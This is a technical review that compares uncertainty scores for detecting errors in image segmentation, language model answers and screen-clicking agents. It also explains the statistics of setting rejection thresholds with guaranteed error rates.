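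Pairwise Dice between the five networks of an ensemble was consistently the best method, and pairwise Dice between dropout passes was a close second. The global mean of the entropy was usually among the worst. On kidney tumours and Covid lesions, replacing a single network and its global mean with an ensemble and pairwise Dice lowered the AURC by more than 0.1, so the Dice score of the accepted segmentations, averaged over all thresholds, rose by more than 0.1. Some of this gain comes from the ensemble's better segmentations, but pairwise Dice also beat the other reductions when all of them used the ensemble.

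The ranking of methods hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure of the distance between outlines instead of Dice. This suggests that the score based on Dice did not do well merely because the test also used Dice.

The random forests improved on the global mean for most datasets but failed badly on prostate scans, which had only 26 cases for training and validation. The five simple features did as well as or better than a much larger set of standard image features. The network that estimates the Dice score often came third, but it did much worse on the prostate and Covid scans. A learned regressor therefore looks like a poor choice for a hospital that has few labelled scans or expects a large shift in its data.

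Guarino and colleagues instead found that the foreground-ratio average was best for detecting failures, but they compared only reductions of the uncertainty map, which excludes pairwise Dice. Since Zenk and colleagues did not test the foreground-ratio average, it is still unknown which of the two is better. A user with a single network and a single pass can only use the foreground-ratio average, because pairwise Dice needs several masks.

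In Guarino and colleagues' tests, the equally weighted class average and the Gaussian mixture detected both unfamiliar images and failures well. The area-weighted class average was in the top group for unfamiliar images but did badly on failures, because many errors were in small objects, which have little weight. Zenk and colleagues saw a similar difference with the Mahalanobis score, which was the best at detecting shifted scans on most datasets but not among the best at detecting failures.

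### How far the studies agree

In all three comparisons, the choice of how to reduce an uncertainty map to one score could matter a great deal, and no reduction was best on every dataset. The results differ most for patches and thresholds. Patches did very well on malignant nodules in the comparison by Kahl and colleagues, gave at best minor improvements over the global mean in the one by Zenk and colleagues, and were in the lower group in the one by Guarino and colleagues.

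Differences in how the thresholds were set may explain part of this. Kahl and colleagues set the threshold separately for each method, so that the share of pixels above it matched the average share of foreground in validation images. Guarino and colleagues used fixed thresholds, which may suit some maps much better than others.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) ran a larger experiment on street scenes, with three network designs, 39 ways of making predictions and 11 pixel scores. They tried both patches and whole-image sums but used the better result for each setting, because they considered Kahl and colleagues' comparison sufficient. Their results therefore do not show which reduction is better, and an operator who must choose one in advance may get worse results than those published.

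The experiment does show that many other factors can change the outcome. When the network also had to separate individual objects, such as two cars side by side, a single pass was the best choice for detecting failures, and many methods that use several predictions did worse. No combination of dataset and network design gave a repeatable improvement over a single pass. Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with a single pass in a non-critical setting, and Kahl and colleagues recommend testing several reductions.

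Changing the reduction cannot help if the predictions contain no sign of the error. In one of Zenk and colleagues' kidney scans, the ensemble labeled tissue outside the kidneys as kidney. All five networks made the same mistake, so pairwise Dice gave the segmentation a high confidence score.

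## Comparisons on language models

In the image studies, the best score changed with the dataset and the task. With text, it also changes with the model, and researchers first have to decide which of a model's free-form answers are correct.

### Small models on three tasks

In June 2026, Ou and colleagues compared 21 scores on five models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and DeepSeek-V3, which they used through its developer's API. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and 164 Python programming problems (HumanEval). They tested sixteen of the scores on models that answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. These are some of the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

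| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Stated probability | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

EigV was within 0.001 of Deg on all four models. On the smaller Qwen3 model, perplexity, which needs only one answer, did slightly better than semantic entropy. On the Llama models, the scores that compare several answers did much better. P(True) was the best score in the table on Qwen3-4B but no better than chance on the larger Llama model, although the two models are similar in size.

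The methods ranked differently again on programming. On Qwen3-1.7B, P(True) scored highest at 0.70, followed by stated probability at 0.66, while semantic entropy scored only 0.53. One likely reason for the low score is that two correct programs can look very different, and an entailment model trained on sentences may not classify them as equivalent. With 164 problems, each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.04, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

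The last row of the table calls for caution. On the smaller Llama model, stated probability and perplexity have similar AUROCs (0.60 and 0.63) but very different AURCs (0.81 and 0.64), which is unlikely if both were computed on the same answers. Asking for a probability probably changed the model's answers, in which case the two measures were evaluated on different mistakes.

### When almost every answer is wrong

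On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, 14 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that correct answers tended to be scored as more uncertain than wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.46 for semantic entropy and 0.39 for perplexity.

The main explanation is probably that the model was almost never right. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, and scores that ranked at close to chance had AURCs of 0.97 to 0.98, which implies that only 2–3% of answers were correct. If the test used GSM8K's standard 1,319 test questions, that is about 30 correct answers. For an AUROC near 0.5, the standard error is roughly:

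standard error ≈ 1 / √(12 × number of correct answers)

This gives a standard error of 0.05 for 30 correct answers, so 0.46 is compatible with chance. Perplexity's 0.39 is two standard errors below 0.5 and harder to attribute to chance. But most of the scores were judged on the same few correct answers, so 14 low values are much weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be. Having few correct answers makes an AUROC imprecise but doesn't bias it. A model that has to guess the result of a multi-step calculation may also be right mainly by luck, which no uncertainty score could detect.

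### Results with written reasoning

Ou and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step before answering. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that Qwen3-1.7B now got about 70% of the problems right. These are its AUROCs without and with reasoning:

| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
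| Deg | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
| BSDetector | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.59 |
| Stated probability | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.50 |

BSDetector combines agreement between sampled answers with the model's own assessment. Deg improved on all three tasks, while perplexity got worse on two. This fits the earlier point that a token probability is conditional on the reasoning before it, whereas separate samples can show that the model might have reasoned differently.

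Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved the ranking measures, averaged over models and scores, by 33% on GSM8K and 4.5% on TriviaQA, but worsened them by 2% on HumanEval. These averages overstate the improvement in the scores, because two of the three ranking measures also rise when the model gets more answers right. The Llama models gained 4%, compared with 24% for the Qwen3 models, and the smaller Llama model still solved only about 6% of the mathematics problems.

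Two methods designed for reasoning, CoT-UQ and Topo-UQ, did badly. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, their AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.57, compared with 0.88 for Deg. Topo-UQ fell to 0.30 on TriviaQA with the smaller Llama model. Ecc, another graph score from Lin and colleagues, had an AUROC of only 0.19 on TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, but reversing its sign would give 0.81. A mistake in the sign or the normalisation therefore seems more likely than a real failure of the method, and these results are a poor reason to reject Ecc.

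### The overall ranking and its limits

Overall, Ou and colleagues rank Deg and EigV first for direct answers, and sequence probability first among scores that need only one answer. They place P(True), stated probability and BSDetector in a third tier. The ranking averages seven measures over the Qwen3 and Llama models. Two of these, the AURC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, always sum to one, so the ranking counts the same result twice. Three others measure calibration. EigV is not a probability, so its calibration depends on how one converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

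The AUROCs are stronger evidence for Deg and EigV. Both measures scored clearly higher than the others on Llama and did well on both Qwen3 models with reasoning, except on programming. For direct answers from Qwen3-4B, sequence probability and P(True) each had an AUROC about 0.1 higher than Deg and EigV.

The four open models are very small by current standards, and only seven scores were available for DeepSeek-V3. Ou and colleagues suggest that correct and incorrect answers are easier to tell apart for DeepSeek-V3 than for the small models on trivia and mathematics. This is doubtful for trivia. DeepSeek-V3's best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.58, lower than the best for any of the small models, and the other two ranking measures were higher because it answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. On GSM8K, BSDetector reached an AUROC of 0.81 and Deg 0.68. On HumanEval, six of the seven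 scores had AUROCs below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 seems to have passed only about a third of the problems, compared with two-thirds for Qwen3-4B. Such a large model is unlikely to be so much worse at programming, so the format of its answers may have caused many of the failures.

### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

Phillips and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores can meet a strict error target, using Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). For each model and question set, they trained a correctness probe on 700 questions, set thresholds on 150 and tested on the remaining 150.

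Their new measure is the target calibration error (TCE). For a target error rate α, they choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among answered calibration questions at or below α. They then measure the error rate R(α) among the answered test questions:

TCE = average of | R(α) − α | over targets from 5% to 30%

The main concern is confidently wrong answers. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen's answers, both correct and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The error rate among these answers limits how safe a system with an entropy threshold can be. On BioASQ, none of the entropy-based scores could bring Ministral's error rate below 15% at a useful coverage.

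The table shows each score alone and combined with the correctness probe. The combined figures are averages over the four models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Questions | Score | AUROC | Excess AURC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.217 → 0.099 | 0.189 → 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy probe | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.122 → 0.079 | 0.083 → 0.063 |
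| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.094 → 0.078 | 0.084 → 0.053 |
| BioASQ | Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.245 → 0.177 | 0.278 → 0.158 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy probe | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.187 → 0.170 | 0.189 → 0.179 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.164 → 0.162 | 0.109 → 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.260 → 0.236 | 0.553 → 0.528 |
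| MedicalQA | Semantic entropy probe | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.273 → 0.234 | 0.551 → 0.498 |
| MedicalQA | Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.206 → 0.224 | 0.411 → 0.494 |

The improvement that Phillips and colleagues describe as consistent across the three question sets is consistent only for the two scores that require less computation. For semantic entropy, the probe helped on TriviaQA but lowered the average AUROC and raised the TCE on the other two sets. The better TCE on TriviaQA comes mostly from Gemma, where it fell from 0.215 to 0.057; it rose slightly for Llama and Qwen.

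The probe's main practical advantage is that it saves computation. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe and the semantic entropy probe together ranked errors about as well as semantic entropy, without sampling ten answers. Users who can sample that many answers have less reason to add a probe, unless their model often repeats the same wrong answer. Qwen did so on TriviaQA, and adding a probe to semantic entropy reduced excess AURC from 0.094 to 0.046.

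The TCE figures for MedicalQA are hard to interpret because Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate as R(α) when no question passes the threshold. Gemma was wrong on 83% of the medical questions, and the average target is 17.5%, so a system that refuses every question gets a TCE of about 0.65. Every score except semantic entropy had a TCE of 0.657 on these questions. A system that refuses every question is useless but gives no wrong answers, yet its TCE is calculated as if it had answered them all.

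The small test sets add noise. At 20% coverage a system answers 30 test questions, so one more error raises the measured error rate by more than three percentage points. The study also covers only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Labelling errors that favour long or short answers

All these results assume that the researchers labelled the answers correctly. For thousands of free-form answers, they usually use a formula or another language model to compare each answer with a reference. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share b of those labelled wrong are really correct. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then:

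measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order should stay the same in a large enough test.

The order can change if the labelling errors depend on something that also affects the score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, identify answer length as an important case. ROUGE-L, a common labelling formula, measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among n words, the usual version gives:

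ROUGE-L (F1) = 2 / (n + 1)

This formula gives "Canberra" a score of 1 but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a score of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, which several studies have used, it labels the second answer wrong. Sequence probability also rates longer answers as more uncertain, so the evaluation credits it with detecting an error that does not exist.

Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long answers, with 30 correct in each group, and length is the uncertainty score. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the formula wrongly marks 15 of the 30 correct long answers as incorrect, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65.

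Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four question sets and four models, with seven methods of labelling the answers. Changing only the labelling method changed the ranking of the scores. The number of words or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty scores under labels based on word overlap or text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, in their original tests of semantic entropy, so their exact rankings deserve less trust than later ones with better labels.

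To find out which labels were right, Santilli and colleagues had four people annotate each of 450 answers. Language model judges agreed most closely with these annotators, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the answer contains the whole reference. This version doesn't penalize extra words, but a model can score well by listing several answers, one of them correct.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes uncertainty scores that are independent of answer length, and also measures how quality varies with length in translation, summarisation and question answering. Removing the effect of length discards useful information if longer answers really are worse on a given task. This can be tested by measuring the relation between length and correctness, using correctness labels that do not themselves depend on length.

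Language model judges can introduce biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty score could inflate the results, because the two may share errors. They also suggest that an answer's style could influence both the judgement and the stated confidence. Phillips and colleagues used a language model's judgements both to train their correctness probe and to test it, so the probe could score better by learning the judge's systematic mistakes. Semantic entropy isn't trained on these judgements, so it could not benefit in this way. People would need to label part of the test set to measure the size of this effect.

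### Same model, different results

Two of the studies tested closely related versions of the same models on TriviaQA. Perplexity and mean negative log-likelihood give the same ranking, so their AUROCs should be comparable:

| Model | Score | Ou and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.61 | 0.66 |
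| Llama 3.2 3B | Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.88 |

For Qwen3, perplexity performs better in one study and semantic entropy in the other, by a wide margin. Differences in model versions, questions and prompts may all contribute to this disagreement. Phillips and colleagues report 52% accuracy for Qwen3, while the figures from Ou and colleagues imply about a third, so Qwen3's answers clearly differed between the studies.

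A prompt that encourages full sentences could account for part of the gap in perplexity. Suppose a model gives the name in its answer a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9. If it writes only the name, the length-normalised probabilities are also 0.5 and 0.9. If it adds five other tokens at 0.98 each, they become 0.88 and 0.97. Ordinary variation in wording can hide a difference that small.

Sampling temperature matters most for scores that compare answers. Phillips and colleagues generated the answer they graded at a temperature of 0.1 and the ten samples for semantic entropy at 1. Take a model that chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at temperature 1:

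| Temperature | Probability of the main answer | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 27% |

A low sampling temperature creates many ties at zero entropy, including ties between correct and confidently wrong answers. A higher temperature breaks some of these ties but also makes sampled answers disagree more on questions that the model would normally get right. Phillips and colleagues used only one pair of temperatures, so the weakness they found in semantic entropy might be partly due to that choice. A comparison between semantic entropy and a probe would be more convincing if the temperature were first tuned on held-out questions.

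### Agents that click on a screen

Clicks avoid most of the labelling problem, because a click either lands inside the target or misses it. Kumar and colleagues compared 27 scores on four open-weight agents and four sets of screenshots, which makes 16 combinations. They group the scores into seven families and report the best member of each family for every combination. The averages of those AUROCs are:

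| Family | Average AUROC of best member |
|---|---|
| Probes and feature density | 0.83 |
| Hybrids of probability and consistency | 0.78 |
| Attention patterns | 0.77 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.73 |
| Response to altered wording or images | 0.68 |
| Self-assessment | 0.63 |

Probes and density scores were best in 13 of the 16 combinations. Choosing each family's best member after seeing the results favours families with many members, but this effect is too small to explain the lead over self-assessment. The probes are also trained on the 20% of examples set aside for calibration, which most of the other scores do not need.

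On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult set of screenshots, replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with a 72-billion-parameter one lowered the AUROC of agreement-based scores by an average of 0.28, while probes and density scores hardly changed. With only five samples per click, a larger model that repeats the same wrong click would give it the same agreement score as a correct click it repeats, as happens with confidently wrong text answers.

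In 14 of the 16 combinations, the best score for detecting a miss was not the best for ranking misses by distance from the target. Density scores had calibration errors above 0.40 in several cases with low accuracy, even after an adjustment on held-out data. An operator can still use these scores to reject bad clicks, but should not present them as probabilities.

For a fixed agent, the 27 scores often ranked similarly across datasets. Over all pairs of open-weight combinations, the average rank correlation was 0.71, and the highest was 0.97. The ranking did not hold for commercial models. The correlation between the 72-billion-parameter open model and three commercial ones averaged 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. The commercial comparison covers only the eight scores that work without access to a model's internals, which excludes the most consistently strong families, so the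 contrast probably exaggerates the difference between open and commercial models. Even so, the results give operators no basis for assuming that a score chosen on an open model will suit a commercial one.

### Results on commercial models

Averaged over the four sets of screenshots, some of the AUROCs on the three commercial models are:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
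| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| CCP, a hybrid score | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, version 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence, version 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Stated confidence did much better on Gemini than on the other two models, and much better than self-assessment did on the open agents. With Gemini, it reached 0.97 on ScreenSpot-V2, the easiest set. Kumar and colleagues suggest that self-assessment is more useful with commercial reasoning models, but the evidence is weak, since self-assessment was close to chance on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several tests.

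Gemini's result may also reflect an unusual kind of error. It hit the target in only 45% of the ScreenSpot-V2 tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar hit rate, while the open 7-billion-parameter model reached 88%. Differences in how the models report coordinates or process images could have caused many of these misses. If Gemini assigned low confidence whenever such a problem occurred, its 0.97 would be weak evidence that it can recognise when it has misunderstood an instruction.

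The two versions of stated confidence use different prompts. The second version was better in seven of the twelve combinations and the first in five. On ScreenSpot-V2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version had an AUROC of 0.52 and the other 0.65, a larger gap than many of those between different scoring methods. An operator who relies on stated confidence should therefore test the exact prompt with the exact model, and test again if either changes.

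## What a threshold can guarantee

After choosing a score, an operator sets a cut-off t in one of three main ways, each supporting a different claim. Chow's rule aims to minimize expected loss. Setting t at a quantile of the scores on normal inputs fixes how often the system rejects such inputs. A risk-controlled threshold has passed a statistical test of the error rate among accepted outputs.

### Chow's rule

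Let C(k, d) be the cost of answering d when the correct class is k, and let γ be the cost of rejecting. If the class probabilities for an input are p_k, the expected cost of answering d is Σ_k p_k × C(k, d), whereas rejecting always costs γ. The cheaper choice is therefore:

accept the best answer if min_d Σ_k p_k × C(k, d) ≤ γ, otherwise reject

This rule takes the option with the lower expected loss for every input, so no other rule can have a lower average loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a correct one has a loss of 0, the left side is one minus the largest probability, and the threshold on that score is γ.

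When errors have unequal costs, the largest probability is the wrong score. Suppose a missed tumour costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and rejecting a scan, which sends it to a doctor, costs 0.5. If the probability of a tumour is 0.04, the expected cost is 0.8 for answering "healthy" and 0.96 for answering "tumour". The system should therefore reject the scan, even though its largest probability is 0.96. Estienne and colleagues warn that decisions may be suboptimal whenever the score does not match the user's costs.

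Chow's rule also needs correct probabilities but includes no check that they are correct. Suppose an overconfident network estimates a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 15%. With γ = 0.1, the system accepts the answer at an expected loss of 0.15, although rejecting it would have limited the loss to 0.1.

Many operators know what error rate they can tolerate but not how heavily to penalize a rejection, so they want the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most α. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) proves that the best rule for this goal has the same form as Chow's rule, which applies a threshold to each input's expected loss. The threshold is usually higher than α, because α limits only the average risk of the accepted inputs. For example, if the chance of error is spread evenly between 0 and 40%, accepting every input with a chance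 of up to 20% gives an average error rate of 10% and a coverage of one half. A target of 10% therefore corresponds to a rejection penalty of 0.2, and the least certain accepted answers are wrong 20% of the time.

Franc and Prusa also show that a score can replace the true chance of error if it ranks inputs in the same order. Finding the cut-off for such a score requires labelled examples.

### Quantiles and conformal prediction

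A quantile threshold needs no labels. When the user has no error tolerance in mind, Choi and colleagues suggest taking the 95% or 99% quantile of the scores on a validation set.

Suppose an operator has 99 scores from normal inputs and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a new normal input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This rate holds for any network and any score, apart from small adjustments for ties.

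The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The true false-alarm rate varies between sets of 99 scores, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and exceeds 5% for 44% of sets. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% has to use the second-highest of the 99 scores as the threshold. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 2%, and the system catches fewer unusual inputs.

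Neither version limits the error rate. Two networks with the same scores get the same threshold even if one is wrong on 1% of inputs and the other on 40%. If a network is wrong on 20% of normal inputs and the threshold rejects 5% of those inputs, at least 15 of every 95 accepted outputs are wrong. This is an error rate of about 16%, even if the scores rank outputs perfectly and every rejected output is an error.

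Conformal prediction applies the same argument to labelled examples. In the split version, the operator scores the correct class of each calibration example, for instance as one minus that class's predicted probability, and takes a quantile of these scores. For a new input, the system returns every class whose score is at or below that quantile. With a 90% quantile, the returned set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, on average over calibration sets and inputs.

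The 90% coverage applies to all inputs together, so accepting an output whenever the set contains exactly one class can give an error rate above 10%. If half of the inputs get a single class, all the misses could fall in that half, and 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2022, extends the argument to other losses, provided that the loss can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk does not meet this condition. In the ten-prediction example at the start, a stricter threshold raised it from 14% to 20%. The share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong does meet it. With n calibration examples, the operator takes the loosest threshold for which:

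(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, this allows four accepted errors. The expected share of accepted errors among all inputs is then at most 5%, again on average over calibration sets. If the system answers only half of its inputs, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

### Testing the error rate among accepted outputs

A risk-controlled threshold starts from the pessimistic hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds α. Suppose a threshold, fixed in advance, accepts n calibration examples, of which k are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly α, the probability of k or fewer errors would be:

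p = Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

A true rate above α would make so few errors even less likely. If p is at most δ, the operator rejects the hypothesis and uses the threshold. With no errors, the condition reduces to:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, the operator needs 29 accepted examples without an error, because 0.9^28 is 0.052 and 0.9^29 is 0.047. For an error rate below 1%, the operator needs 299. Only accepted examples count, so at 30% coverage the operator would have to label about 100 examples to get 29 accepted ones, and about 1,000 to get 299.

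These are the smallest numbers of accepted examples that pass the test at 95% confidence:

| Errors among accepted | Target 10%, one threshold | Target 1%, one threshold | Target 10%, choosing among 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 73 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 96 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 116 |

To pass the test, the observed error rate must be well below the target in a small sample but can be closer to it in a larger one. With 1,000 accepted examples and a target of 10%, the test passes with up to 84 errors, or 8.4%. Phillips and colleagues used thresholds with no such margin for chance. When the observed rate equals the target, the true rate is above it roughly half the time.

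The confidence refers to the draw of the calibration set. If 100 operators each drew their own set and tested one threshold, at most about five would end up with a threshold whose true error rate is too high, and they would not know which five. This is still a stronger guarantee than an average over calibration sets, because it limits how often an operator gets a bad threshold.

### Searching for the loosest threshold

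An operator usually wants the loosest threshold that passes, but testing many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If 100 thresholds all have error rates slightly above 10%, each can pass by luck with a probability of up to 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which raises the required number of error-free examples from 29 to 73.

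Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), works as follows:

1. Sort the m calibration examples by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute an upper bound b on the true error rate. The bound is the error rate at which so few errors would have a probability of only δ divided by the number of steps.
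3. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold halfway along the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. Stop after log₂ m steps, rounded up.

A search among 100 thresholds takes seven steps, so it needs 47 error-free examples instead of 73. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states the same guarantee for automatic data labelling: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true selective risk is at most the target.

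Geifman and El-Yaniv state their theorem without any assumption about the score, but the proof seems to have a small gap. It allows for one false pass per step, as if the thresholds were fixed in advance, although each threshold in the search depends on earlier results. The guarantee still holds if the true error rate rises steadily with coverage. In that case, if a safe threshold fails by mistake, the search moves only to stricter thresholds, which are also safe, so a false pass can occur only along one fixed sequence of thresholds. For a score without this property, the proof does not fully establish the stated confidence.

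The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 images for calibration. For a target error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence, it accepted 78% of the calibration images, with an error rate of 0.79%. On the other 5,000 images, it accepted 79%, with an error rate of 0.92%. The test error stayed below the published bound for all six targets tested.

The published bounds look too tight, however. With 31 errors in about 3,900 accepted images, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of roughly 1.5%. The paper reports 0.99%, which would correspond to a confidence of about 88%. The claim of a guaranteed 1% error on CIFAR-10 depends on these figures, though the theorem does not. The paper's headline ImageNet result, a 2% top-5 error rate with 99.9% confidence at almost 60% coverage, should be checked in the same way.

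*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for a threshold as multiple hypothesis testing. The method computes a p-value for the hypothesis that a candidate threshold's risk exceeds the target. After correcting for multiple tests, it returns every threshold for which this hypothesis is rejected. The guarantee covers all the returned thresholds together, so the operator can pick the one with the highest coverage without correcting again. The method does not require risk to fall as the threshold becomes stricter.

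The method also handles losses between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Dice score of a segmentation. When outputs are either right or wrong, its general p-value formula requires more accepted examples than the exact binomial formula. With one error and a target error rate of 10%, the general formula requires 56 instead of 46.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of the cost of searching. The operator puts the thresholds in order before looking at the calibration labels, usually from strict to loose, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. Here is an example with five thresholds, a target of 10% and δ = 0.05:

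| Accepted | Errors | p-value | Fixed sequence (0.05) | Bonferroni (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.042 | passes | fails |
| 60 | 1 | 0.014 | passes | fails |
| 100 | 3 | 0.008 | passes | passes |
| 150 | 8 | 0.031 | passes | fails |
| 200 | 14 | 0.093 | fails, stop | fails |

The fixed sequence allows the threshold that accepts 150 examples, while Bonferroni allows only the one that accepts 100. The fixed sequence needs no correction because testing stops at the first failure. A threshold whose true error rate is too high can therefore be accepted only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. This bound holds for any number of thresholds, so 29 error-free examples can still be enough.

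*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same procedure, starting with short lists of recommendations and lengthening them until the test fails. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that split conformal prediction also fits this scheme. Its risk moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, so the order is obvious.

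An early failure ends a fixed sequence. If the strictest threshold accepts only 20 examples, the p-value is 0.12 even without an error, and the procedure certifies nothing. One confident error among the first 30 accepted examples has the same effect. The operator can avoid testing on too few examples by starting with a threshold that accepts more, provided the choice doesn't depend on the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that splits δ among several starting points. With 20 starting points, each test needs 57 error-free examples, still fewer than 73.

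The promises compare as follows:

| Method | Promise | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Lowest expected cost | If the probabilities are correct |
| Quantile of normal scores | False-alarm rate of at most α | On average over calibration sets |
| Split conformal prediction | Set contains the correct class with probability of at least 1 − α | On average over calibration sets |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss of at most α | On average over calibration sets |
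| SGR, *Learn then Test* | Risk of at most α | For at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets |

The last four rows also require new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration examples.

### Why a poor score costs coverage

The test counts errors among accepted examples and does not depend on how the score works. Suppose a classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the score is a random number. The error rate is then 20% at every threshold. For a target of 10%, a threshold that accepts 29 examples would pass only if all 29 were correct, which has a probability of 0.0015. The system will almost certainly reject every input, which meets the target but is useless. If the score instead ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the same classifier could answer 89% of inputs by accepting all the correct answers and enough wrong ones to make up a tenth of the total.

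*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on four-option school science questions. With a target error rate of 10%, a score based on the probability of the chosen option let Qwen3-4B answer 85% of questions, while a linear probe trained to predict correctness let it answer only 5%. The error rate exceeded the target in about the same share of trials, 11% for the probability score and 10% for the probe.

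The probe's result is more likely due to high confidence in some wrong answers, or to nearly equal scores for many questions, than to poor calibration. Salem and colleagues attribute the result to poor calibration, but a search over quantiles of the score depends only on how the score ranks the questions.

### Certifying groups separately

An overall error rate can hide large differences between easy and hard questions. If 80% of the accepted questions are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of 30%, the overall rate is 10%. A user who asks mostly hard questions will get wrong answers much more often than the guaranteed rate.

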